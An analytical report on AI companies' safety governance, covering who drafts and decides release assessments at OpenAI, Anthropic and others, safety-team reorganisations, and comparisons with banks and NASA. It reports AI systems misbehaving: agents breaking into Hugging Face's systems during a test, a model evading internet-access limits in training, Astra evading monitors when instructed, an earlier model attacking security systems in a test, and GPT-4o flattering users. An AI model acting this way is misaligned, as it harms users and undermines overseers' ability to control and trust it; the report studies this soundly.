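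The newer framework gives more people oversight, but the chief executive still makes release decisions, because the document refers readers back to the 2025 framework on that subject. The directors of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for following the EU's code, oversee systemic risk for European purposes. Important changes to the newer framework go to them and to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight".

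### Anthropic sends the objections along with the draft

Anthropic's in-house experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Other staff then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The experts may revise the report in response, but Anthropic doesn't require them to. Either way, the feedback goes with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer and, after the decision, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

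This limits the drafters' power, because they can ignore an objection but can't keep it from the people who decide. The Pentagon's briefing on Iraq would have been much less misleading if the Defense Intelligence Agency's objections had gone to the White House with it.

The chief executive and the officer share the decision, but the policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between them. If both must agree, the officer has a veto but, as an employee, may find it hard to use against the chief executive.

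The officer's job is unusually broad. Besides approving releases, the officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, checks major contracts against it and receives complaints that someone has broken it. To address the conflict of interest, Anthropic also sends complaints about the officer to at least one board member. The board gets a quarterly summary of all complaints, including unfounded ones.

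Anthropic's board and trust usually learn of a decision only after management has made it. But if a report relies heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models are already dangerous, Anthropic can't go ahead on that argument until both bodies approve the report. OpenAI's rule for a similar situation is less strict because it sets conditions but doesn't require a second body to agree that OpenAI has met them.

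However, the rule applies only when marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, and the drafters can strongly influence whether it appears to. They could mention competitors briefly in the report and base most of the argument on the model's benefits or the company's own safeguards. The trustees receive the internal feedback, so a colleague who noticed this could tell them, though perhaps only after the decision.

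The trust also elects some of the company's directors, which gives it long-run influence over the board that approves changes to the policy.

### Who outside Anthropic reads the report

Anthropic must commission an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version also leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge the conclusions. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the overall rate of AI progress.

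The chief executive, the officer, the board and the trust can each declare that the second condition is met. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report. This may be its most useful power over these reports, because the trust doesn't have to wait for management to decide that a model has crossed the threshold.

The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't have a close personal relationship with anyone at the company. Reviewers see nearly everything and may publish criticism, as long as they don't reveal confidential information. Since July 2026 Anthropic has made clear that it may divide a report among several reviewers, so it's possible that no single outsider will read the whole argument.

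The same update reduced the number of staff who see the full report, from everyone with regular clearance to a promised minimum of 200 employees. Anthropic said some details were too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. The rest of the staff get a version with as few cuts as possible.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026) that METR had questioned the methods behind the Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. Outside reviewers can be useful even when they would have made the same decision, because weak reasoning might give the wrong answer for the next model.

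The August 2026 report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also includes an unusual internal review, in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of whether its models might act against their developer's wishes. A model can catch mistakes in such an assessment, but its approval is weak evidence, because a model with bad aims would also have reason to approve. Anthropic's policy contains a similar warning that AI systems may one day do much of the research behind risk assessments and may be able to tamper with the evidence.

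About once a year, Anthropic also pays an outside party to check whether the company has followed its own main procedures. The review doesn't assess whether the decisions were good.

### What version 3 changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was a public commitment, as described in version 2.2, not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk below an acceptable level. Under version 3, that commitment no longer applies regardless of what other companies do. Anthropic now publishes a list of measures it plans to take itself and a more demanding list it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

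Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic still commits to delaying if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It also commits to delaying if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic can't yet match them.

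Both situations require good information about competitors. In the more likely case, where several companies are close together and some are careless, the policy doesn't require a delay. The chief executive and the officer decide whether the benefits justify the risks.

Critics and defenders disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, argues that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, concluded in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow in practice. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

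The change also affected the balance of power inside the company. Under the old policy, if staff found that a model had crossed a threshold, the chief executive had to put stronger safeguards in place or publicly change the policy. Under the new policy, the same finding goes into a report that leaders weigh against other considerations. Staff now write about a wider range of questions, but their conclusions are less binding on the company.

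Anthropic had good reason to rely less on thresholds, since it was already finding it hard to rule out that a model had crossed one. Just before the rewrite, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automated research, but it still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. The report gave outsiders more to examine than a bare statement that the model was below the threshold.

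Anthropic has also held back a model, Mythos, at some cost to itself. According to thezvi, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the delay among other such decisions when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the company in autumn 2026. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic is sometimes willing to wait, but weaker evidence of what it will do when a competitor is about to overtake it.

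### Six companies compared

Other developers disclose less. Google's framework is from 2026, but Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* are from 2025, so those three companies may have changed their practice since. The table applies the four questions from the start of this report.

| Company | Who writes the first draft? | Who may comment, and for how long? | Who decides, and who can stop a release? | What is the default? |
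|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Author undisclosed | Safety Advisory Group, sometimes outside experts; time undisclosed | Chief executive or designee; the board can reverse the decision and its committee can delay | Delay at High until safeguards are good enough |
| Anthropic | In-house experts | Before the decision, staff and usually some outsiders, time undisclosed; after it, any formal outside reviewers, 30 days | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases the board and trust must also approve | No automatic delay, except in the two situations involving competitors |
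| Google DeepMind | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Launch Review forum | Launch if the model reaches no listed capability level |
| Meta | Undisclosed | Research or product teams, other reviewers if needed; time undisclosed | A leadership team | No release at its "high" risk level |
| Microsoft | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Executive officers or their delegates | Pause if the company can't reduce the risk enough |
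| xAI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Release if test scores stay within set limits |

The companies disclose more about the default than about any other part of the process, and least about drafting. This gap matters because the drafter can have a lot of influence over a busy decider. Anthropic gives its formal outside reviewers 30 days, but they comment after the chief executive has approved the report. None of the six companies has published how long reviewers get before the decision, so outsiders can't tell whether a comment round was serious or, like Tarn's, two hurried days.

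### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of a company overruling its own testers involved an ordinary product update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, agreed with them far too readily, and could encourage their doubts, anger or rash plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the episode in a May post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

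Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who were given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of them had named flattery as the problem, and the tests OpenAI used to approve launches did not check for it.

The company launched on the strength of favourable numbers, despite an unease that testers couldn't explain very well. It later called this the wrong decision.

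The choice to release the model despite testers' doubts is understandable, because testers often have vague doubts and a company that stopped for all of them would release very little. But the user-test numbers were bad evidence of whether the model was too flattering. People tend to like being flattered, so a test of how much users enjoy a model will give a flattering one a high score. OpenAI also found that it had probably made the problem worse in training by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

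The expert testers distrusted the quantitative results but had no figures of their own to counter them. Afterwards OpenAI said that it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and would treat problems such as deception or unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even on qualitative evidence. It also planned to let some users try new versions early and to test for flattery before launch. The testers still had no veto, but the company had committed to giving their judgement more weight.

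Flattery is not among the severe harms that the Preparedness Framework tracks, so this case offers little evidence of how the Safety Advisory Group works. It does show how OpenAI weighed measured results against professional judgement when the two conflicted, though here OpenAI could undo the mistake within days.

### Who judged Astra, and what the judgement stopped

Astra was a much harder case because OpenAI had to deal with two problems at once. In the summer of 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. Astra wasn't involved. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra might be far better at hacking than earlier models.

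| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's judgement | What stopped or restarted |
|---|---|---|
| After the break-in | Its research systems needed stronger protection | Some frontier training stopped for two weeks |
| 7 August | It couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical | Astra work that didn't meet new security rules stopped |
| 18 August | It needed more evidence of good behaviour before its largest run | That run stayed on hold |
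| 28 August | The new requirements were in place | The large run restarted |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical, and its safeguards were good enough for release | OpenAI prepared a release with limited access to hacking abilities |
| 3 September | Astra was ready | OpenAI released it |

OpenAI relied on expert assessments and its early tests for the first judgement. For the second, experts watched Astra find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI decided this met the Critical threshold.

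The company's announcements in August and on 1 September let outsiders check the reasoning behind these judgements, but they use "we" throughout and never identify the person or group that made them. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should have reviewed the evidence, and the chief executive or a designee should have made the final decision. The announcements don't show whether the two agreed, or whether the board's committee considered a delay.

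OpenAI was clearer about who could stop individual pieces of work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch OpenAI's models during training and testing. If a monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

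This rule is well designed because it gives people who understand the work the right to stop it and makes stopping the default. The company has also committed substantial resources to it, since monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. But an unnecessary pause in one training run costs little compared with delaying a flagship product, which may be why OpenAI has no similar rule for releases.

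It is harder to tell whether OpenAI obeyed its own rule to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards. In August OpenAI stopped part of the work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. It could argue that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, or that the new controls were the required standard. The first argument is weak, because OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. The second is reasonable, but it means the company wrote the standard while it was waiting to release the first model that had to meet it. A company is most likely to weaken a standard at that point, and a framework is supposed to help by having the company write the rules before it knows which product they will delay.

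The judgement still changed what the company did. OpenAI reported heavy costs and delays to its research, and a significant number of jobs were still paused in mid-August. It moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first. It also initially limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company acknowledged that the limits would block some legitimate work by people defending their own systems.

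The evidence that Astra was safe enough to release was mixed. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked them 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI released Astra because the company relied mainly on the model's good behaviour, with monitoring as a backup.

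Six days after the release, OpenAI updated its system card to explain more fully how the temptation test related to Astra's training and what the results couldn't prove. The company's leaders may have known this beforehand, but outside readers had to judge the release without it for almost a week.

### Should one person be able to overrule everyone?

OpenAI's chief executive can overrule every safety body below the board. This alarms critics because the chief executive also chooses the advisory group, funds the safety work and approves changes to the framework. The people responsible for raising safety objections therefore depend on the person whose decisions they may need to oppose. The chief executive is also responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position, and so is usually under pressure to release.

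Defenders of having a single decider reply that someone has to be accountable. If several committees can each block a release, each can blame the others for a bad delay or launch. Members may also bargain their way to a text that nobody objects to, as the Joint Chiefs did in the 1960s. With one decider, staff know whom to persuade, and the public can hold that decider responsible for the result.

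A hypothetical example shows what each side is worried about. Suppose a company has five safety bodies that make mistakes independently, and each would block 10 per cent of safe models and 50 per cent of dangerous ones. If only one body has a veto, the company blocks models at those rates. If all five have one, it blocks about 41 per cent of safe models (1 − 0.9⁵) and about 97 per cent of dangerous ones (1 − 0.5⁵).

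Giving five bodies a veto might be worth the delays for a model that could help to kill thousands of people, but it would be absurd for a product update like GPT-4o's. All five would probably read the same report, so their mistakes wouldn't be independent. If that report left out a danger, all five might miss it. A second team with its own access to the model could add more safety than several more committees reading the first team's summary.

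Accountability is a good reason to give one person the right to decide, but it doesn't justify having the same person appoint the reviewers or approve changes to the rules. The argument also works only if others find out when that person has rejected advice. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a major release, but its list of what it will disclose doesn't include the advisory group's recommendation. Employees can ask for a summary of that recommendation, but the public can't.

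A board is the usual check on a chief executive, but its formal powers may be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, then agreed within five days to take him back after most of the staff threatened to leave. That dispute wasn't about a particular release, but a board that can object only by removing the chief executive will rarely object. The power to delay one release until management answers a specific concern is much smaller, so directors are more likely to use it.

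Anthropic's arrangement is better in some respects, since the board has to approve changes to the policy and objections accompany the report. But two people inside the company still decide most releases. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic goes further in its policy, arguing that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to judge whether each developer's case for safety is good enough.

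## Moving safety staff closer to or further from product teams

A safety framework can name the person who makes the final decision without specifying where the safety researchers work, who promotes them, or when they first see a new model. Managers can change these arrangements with a memo. Such changes can have large effects, because they may alter how much the people drafting a risk assessment learn about the model and how much they stand to lose by writing something unwelcome.

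### Three places to put the safety staff

Tarn, the fictional developer, could keep its safety researchers in a separate unit under the executive who also runs research and product. It could spread them among the research and product teams. Or it could keep them in a separate unit that reports directly to the chief executive or the board instead.

| Placement | What reaches the staff | How early | Who sets their careers | Who can overrule them |
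|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate unit under a shared executive | Nearly finished models and whatever the builders send | Usually late | The head of safety, whose own boss answers for launches | That boss, then the chief executive |
| Inside research or product teams | Training plans, early versions, everyday conversation | From the start | The managers who build or sell the model | The same managers, often informally |
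| Separate unit under the chief executive or board | Whatever its rights of access cover | Early only if it can demand access during training | The chief executive or board | Only the chief executive or board |

A separate unit under a shared executive can set its own standards and write frank reports, but it has to wait for other teams to hand over their models. If Tarn 5 arrives three weeks before launch, the unit may find a problem that an engineer could have fixed with little work in the spring.

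Researchers inside the training team would probably have heard about that problem in the spring, but they are easier to silence. A manager who doesn't want a worrying result written up can give the researcher more urgent work, and the chief executive will never see a written disagreement.

A safety unit that reports to top leadership is harder to silence, but product teams can more easily withhold information from it. The Pentagon's Systems Analysis office had this problem because it relied on the armed services for many of its facts. Such a safety unit needs a written right to test models during training, or it will know only what the developers choose to share.

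Researchers can sit with a team without reporting to its manager. Tarn could seat its researchers with the training team and have the head of safety decide their pay and their next job. NASA's technical authority similarly gives engineers on a project a chain of command outside that project.

### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men left in May 2024. Leike complained publicly that safety had come second to "shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

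OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved the remaining members into its wider research groups, according to Fortune (2024). The journalist Aaron Holmes thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority, partly because it seemed to put more power directly under Sam Altman, the chief executive. But Leike's complaint also points to a risk of separate units, since Superalignment couldn't count on getting what it needed even with its own name, famous leaders and a promised budget.

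In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit OpenAI that April, told Fortune that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) and that only about 16 remained. He thought the others had given up one by one. His figures are estimates, and OpenAI might define safety work differently.

In October 2024 OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team, which advised the company on its own and the world's readiness for very capable AI. Miles Brundage, who led the team, left partly because of limits on what he could publish. Fortune reported that OpenAI gave some of the team's work to its new chief economist and reassigned the other staff. The team was closer to an analytic unit than a testing group, so OpenAI lost a source of general advice to its leaders but kept the people who measured what its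 models could do.

Mission Alignment was even less connected to releases. OpenAI created it in September 2024 to promote the company's stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone. By February 2026 the company had disbanded it and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. The team's closure is weak evidence about how carefully OpenAI tests models, though lists of the company's closed safety teams usually include it.

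In March 2026 Altman gave up direct oversight of safety and put it under the chief research officer, Mark Chen, according to the Intelligibberish blog post *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*. In July Maxwell Zeff reported in WIRED that Chen had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him temporarily. Heidecke's job had included the tests for dangerous abilities, according to Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026).

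Jain now reported to Glaese, Glaese to Chen, and Chen to Altman. OpenAI's safety staff still had their own head and were not spread among the product teams, but their reporting line, which had led directly to the chief executive, now passed through the people in charge of building models. Glaese specializes in alignment, the work of making models do what their developers intend, so she may be a more sympathetic boss than one might expect from the organization chart. A successor who had spent a career making models more capable might be less sympathetic.

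Several other people with safety or ethics jobs left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Achiam; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. A company that loses so many experienced people at once also loses their memory of earlier decisions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* points out that it would be unfair to assume they all left over the same disagreement.

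### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team worked out whether the company's models could cause catastrophes and how to prevent them. In mid-August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had each taken over a subject, such as biology or hacking. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, OpenAI had described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

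The team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February, stayed at OpenAI to work on AI that can improve itself. The Italian news agency Adnkronos cites the newspaper's report for this in *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

OpenAI denied the main claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the company had strong research leaders for hacking, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. The Next Web added the denial to its article, Constantin's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. OpenAI sent the same statement to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat, which changed its headline to *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk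 Team* (2026).

Both sides agree that different senior people are responsible for different subjects, but they disagree about whether those people and their staff still make up a Preparedness team. Part of the dispute may be about what "team" means, because three leaders with the same boss could count as one team or as three.

It would help more to know whether anyone still writes a single account of everything dangerous a model can do. Constantin argued that no one team now saw all of a model's dangers. OpenAI's answer implies that Jain does, and the Safety Advisory Group should too. But a manager who receives three separate reports is less able to judge the overall danger than a team that has argued about them together. The attack on Hugging Face that summer was both a hacking problem and a failure to control the models, so a specialist in either could have thought it was someone else's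 responsibility.

About a week after the reported split, OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, so the new arrangement did not stop it from reaching a conclusion against its own interests. This is decent evidence that the hacking specialists could still find a danger and get the company to act on it. It is weaker evidence about dangers that don't fit within one subject, and the specialists may have begun the work under the old structure.

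### Resignations, dismissals and outside assessors

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its major launches, resigned in early October 2026. According to the Israeli newspaper Globes (2026), he had overseen the reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework.

Robinson's criticism concerned culture and speed more than reporting lines. As quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wrote that OpenAI was failing to take the care he thought necessary as it sprinted "from one launch to the next". One of his examples was a model that got around limits on its internet access during training. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. If Robinson is right about the pace, moving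 the safety staff to a different manager wouldn't solve the problem, although a manager outside research might have less reason to keep up that pace.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They published a letter asking the board and the company's safety committees to protect open discussion of safety and ensure that advanced models can be monitored. They also warned that the dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking up. OpenAI said an investigation had found clear breaches of its rules on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

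Outsiders can't tell who is right about the alleged breach, and a company has to be able to enforce rules about secrets. But OpenAI's reply was "a note from our research leaders". When research leaders run safety, they defend the dismissal of people whose findings could delay the leaders' own work, which makes even a fair dismissal hard to distinguish from retaliation. A decision by the board's safety committee would have been easier for the remaining staff to trust.

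In November OpenAI brought in four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose staff would work inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They can receive unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring records, and can talk to the engineers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will look for models that secretly work against their developers. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

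The pilot gives assessors early access without giving OpenAI control over their careers, a combination that none of the three placements fully achieves. But the assessors still need OpenAI's permission to return. Many safety researchers said the pilot fell far short of the "employee level" access Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessors study particular questions and don't draft the company's own assessment of a release, so they add a check but don't replace the people who left.

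### xAI and Meta

If its former employees are right, Elon Musk's company xAI has gone further in doing without a separate safety unit. In February 2026, a few weeks after xAI's chatbot Grok caused an outcry by producing sexualised images of real people, including children, some former employees told The Verge that safety was a dead organisation at the company. Musk replied that safety was everyone's job at xAI, and dismissed a separate safety department as a fake one with no power that existed to ease outsiders' concerns.

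He is partly right. A safety department with no power can be worse than none if it makes everyone else feel that someone is dealing with the problem. Engineers who feel responsible for safety will also catch mistakes that inspectors would miss. But when safety is everyone's job and a launch is due soon, nobody in particular has time to run another test or has to explain afterwards why it wasn't run. xAI itself said in its 2025 framework that it intended to assign an owner to each main risk, which is better than relying on everyone.

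Meta has moved many routine risk decisions to its product teams. In May 2025 the reporters Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond, who had seen internal documents, described a plan to automate up to 90 per cent of the reviews of new features for harm to users' privacy or to society. Human reviewers previously had to approve such changes. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. People review a feature if it raises new risks or the team asks them to.

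Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep human experts for new or complicated ones. The documents showed it was also considering automation for more sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 it cut jobs in its risk organisation. These reviews mostly concern features of apps such as Instagram, while Meta's Frontier AI Framework covers releases of powerful AI models.

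The plan shows how drafting authority can move without anyone announcing it. The AI system decides mainly from the questionnaire, so the product team now writes the evidence used to judge its own feature. An honest team may leave out a danger because it doesn't know what a privacy expert would ask. Features also used to wait for a reviewer, but now they go ahead unless the software or the team sends them to one. This is obviously sensible for a new colour scheme and saves the reviewers' time for harder cases, but it is much less clear whether the software can recognise those cases.

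### The case for integration and the case for separation

Mark Chen began his case with speed, telling staff in the July memo that OpenAI was training models much faster, that the time between releases had fallen sharply, and that coordinating safety work was harder than ever. He told WIRED that safety should be part of developing the most advanced models and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A separate unit that needs five weeks for a thorough review will always be late if the company releases a model every month.

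Integration has benefits besides speed. Many safety properties depend on how developers train a model, and a tester who first sees it after training can often only add filters. OpenAI's GPT-4o update flattered users partly because of a reward the company had added in training. A safety researcher on the training team might have questioned that reward before it did any damage. Engineers may also tell a colleague about a worrying result that they would hesitate to report to an inspector.

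Critics of the July change worried about who would push back. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* argues that the reporting structure matters more than how many people have left, and picks out Chen's remark about the faster pace. The remark supports both sides, because faster releases make it more useful to have safety staff in the room but also increase the pressure on them to agree. Glaese and Chen have to weigh a delay against research goals they are also responsible for, so they may reject a warning before it reaches Altman.

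Where safety staff should sit depends largely on how often they would notice a danger and how often they would report it to someone who can act. Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers inside the training team would notice 80 out of 100 serious problems but report only 60 per cent of those to the chief executive, who would hear about 48. A separate unit might notice only 50 but report 95 per cent of them, so the chief executive would again hear about 48. Neither noticing more problems nor reporting a larger share of them is enough to show that one arrangement is better. If the separate unit had access during training and so noticed 70 problems, the chief executive would hear about 67. If the researchers stayed with the training team but someone outside research controlled their careers, and they therefore reported 90 per cent of what they noticed, the chief executive would hear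 about 72.

It is probably best to accChen's argument for early involvement but reject his conclusion about who should be in charge. Safety staff need to be near the training team to learn things early, but they can do that without reporting to the head of research. Chen might reply that people with a different boss are slower to cooperate and that disputes would go up to Altman more often. That is a real drawback, but a chief executive ought to hear about disputes over whether a model is too dangerous.

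### What happened at banks

Banks have faced the same choice for much longer. A bank's *chief risk officer* oversees the limits on how much the bank can lend or bet, and may report to the chief executive, the board or another executive. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 let researchers compare these arrangements.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied 372 American banks, with details of the risk officer's position for a smaller group. They measured shareholders' gains or losses from July 2007 to the end of 2008, and each bank's return on equity (profit relative to the shareholders' money). Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly less badly on both measures than those where the officer reported to the chief executive or elsewhere. More familiar signs of good governance,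 such as an independent board, mostly had no clear relationship with performance or were associated with worse results.

This evidence favours reporting past the chief executive, which is more than most critics of OpenAI have asked for. But it comes from a single crisis, and share prices reflect much besides risk control. These figures would look the same whether a risk officer had prevented a disaster or just happened to work at a bank with few bad mortgages.

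Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, followed 72 large American banking groups from 1995 to 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each group's risk management was. The index was higher if the group had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and among the five best-paid people, and if the officer's pay was high compared with the chief executive's. It was also higher if the board's risk committee had experienced directors and met often. Including pay was clever, because it reflects something about an officer's standing that an organisation chart may not show.

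The main measure of danger was *tail risk*, the average fall in a group's shares on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. Groups with a higher index before the crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns during it. Over the whole period, a higher index in one year went with lower tail risk and higher returns on assets in the next. Stronger controls therefore did not seem to make these banks less profitable over the long run, although a bank with weak controls might have earned more in the boom years.

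Neither study can fully rule out that careful banks both take fewer risks and choose strong risk officers. In a hypothetical group of 100 banks, 50 are cautious and lose 20 per cent in a crisis, and 50 are bold and lose 40 per cent. Risk officers make no difference to these losses, but 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the bold ones have a strong officer. The banks with strong officers lose 24 per cent on average, and the others lose 36 per cent. A researcher might wrongly credit the officers with the gap of 12 percentage points.

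Ellul and Yerramilli used the previous year's index, which makes it less likely that their results arose because a good year led a bank to hire a better risk officer. Using the earlier index doesn't rule out that a new chief executive appointed a strong officer and cut risky lending at the same time. But a bank that plans to take large risks has more reason to hire a strong officer, which could make the studies understate what such officers achieve.

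JPMorgan's losses in London in 2012 show how risk controls can fail both inside a trading team and outside it. An office that invested the bank's spare money adopted a new model for measuring its risk, and the measured risk fell by about half. The model's designer worked for the traders, who benefited from looser limits, and the calculations contained spreadsheet errors. The bank's independent reviewers approved the model after limited testing, under pressure to finish quickly. The office went on to lose at least $6.2 billion.

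Banks are an imperfect guide to AI companies. A bank's risk officer has decades of data on unpaid loans, and bank supervisors expect the board to listen. A safety head at an AI company would bring the board much less certain warnings. The bank studies also measured rank and reporting lines, not where the risk staff sat. They therefore give no reason to keep safety researchers away from the training team, but they are moderate evidence against letting the head of research decide what happens to those researchers' warnings and careers.

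## When managers overrule engineers: NASA and Boeing

The research on bank risk officers used share prices and organisation charts, which don't show what happens when a manager rejects a specialist's warning. Accident investigators can often find out, because they question everyone involved. They did this after the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia* and after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. In all three cases, people close to the work had seen signs of danger, and the managers who could have stopped the work also had to keep it on schedule.

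### The call before the *Challenger* launch

NASA planned to launch *Challenger* from Florida on the morning of 28 January 1986. Morton Thiokol had built the shuttle's booster rockets in sections, with rubber O-rings to seal the joints. The day before the launch, engineers at Thiokol's plant in Utah learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). No shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), and on that flight hot gas had leaked past a seal. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to plugging a crack with a brick instead of a sponge.

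The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed that evening from testimony. On a conference call that began at 8:45, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching until the O-rings reached 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he couldn't recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch over Thiokol's objection, which in practice gave the contractor a veto.

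Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, disputed the engineers' reasoning. Shuttles had flown 24 times with no temperature rule for the joints, and he thought Thiokol was inventing one on the eve of a launch. He said such a rule might force NASA to wait until April. He had a fair point about the evidence, since Boisjoly admitted that he couldn't quantify his concern, and someone on the call pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F.

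Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without the engineers. Kilminster rejoined the call and recommended launching. NASA asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

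The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer. Mason said NASA's remarks hadn't affected him much. Whatever his motives, the engineers could only advise, and the managers who could veto the launch also had to keep NASA happy.

### Proving that it is unsafe

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Explaining why he had changed his mind, Lund later testified that NASA had always made Thiokol prove its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening he felt he had to prove they would fail, and he couldn't. Boisjoly described the call the same way.

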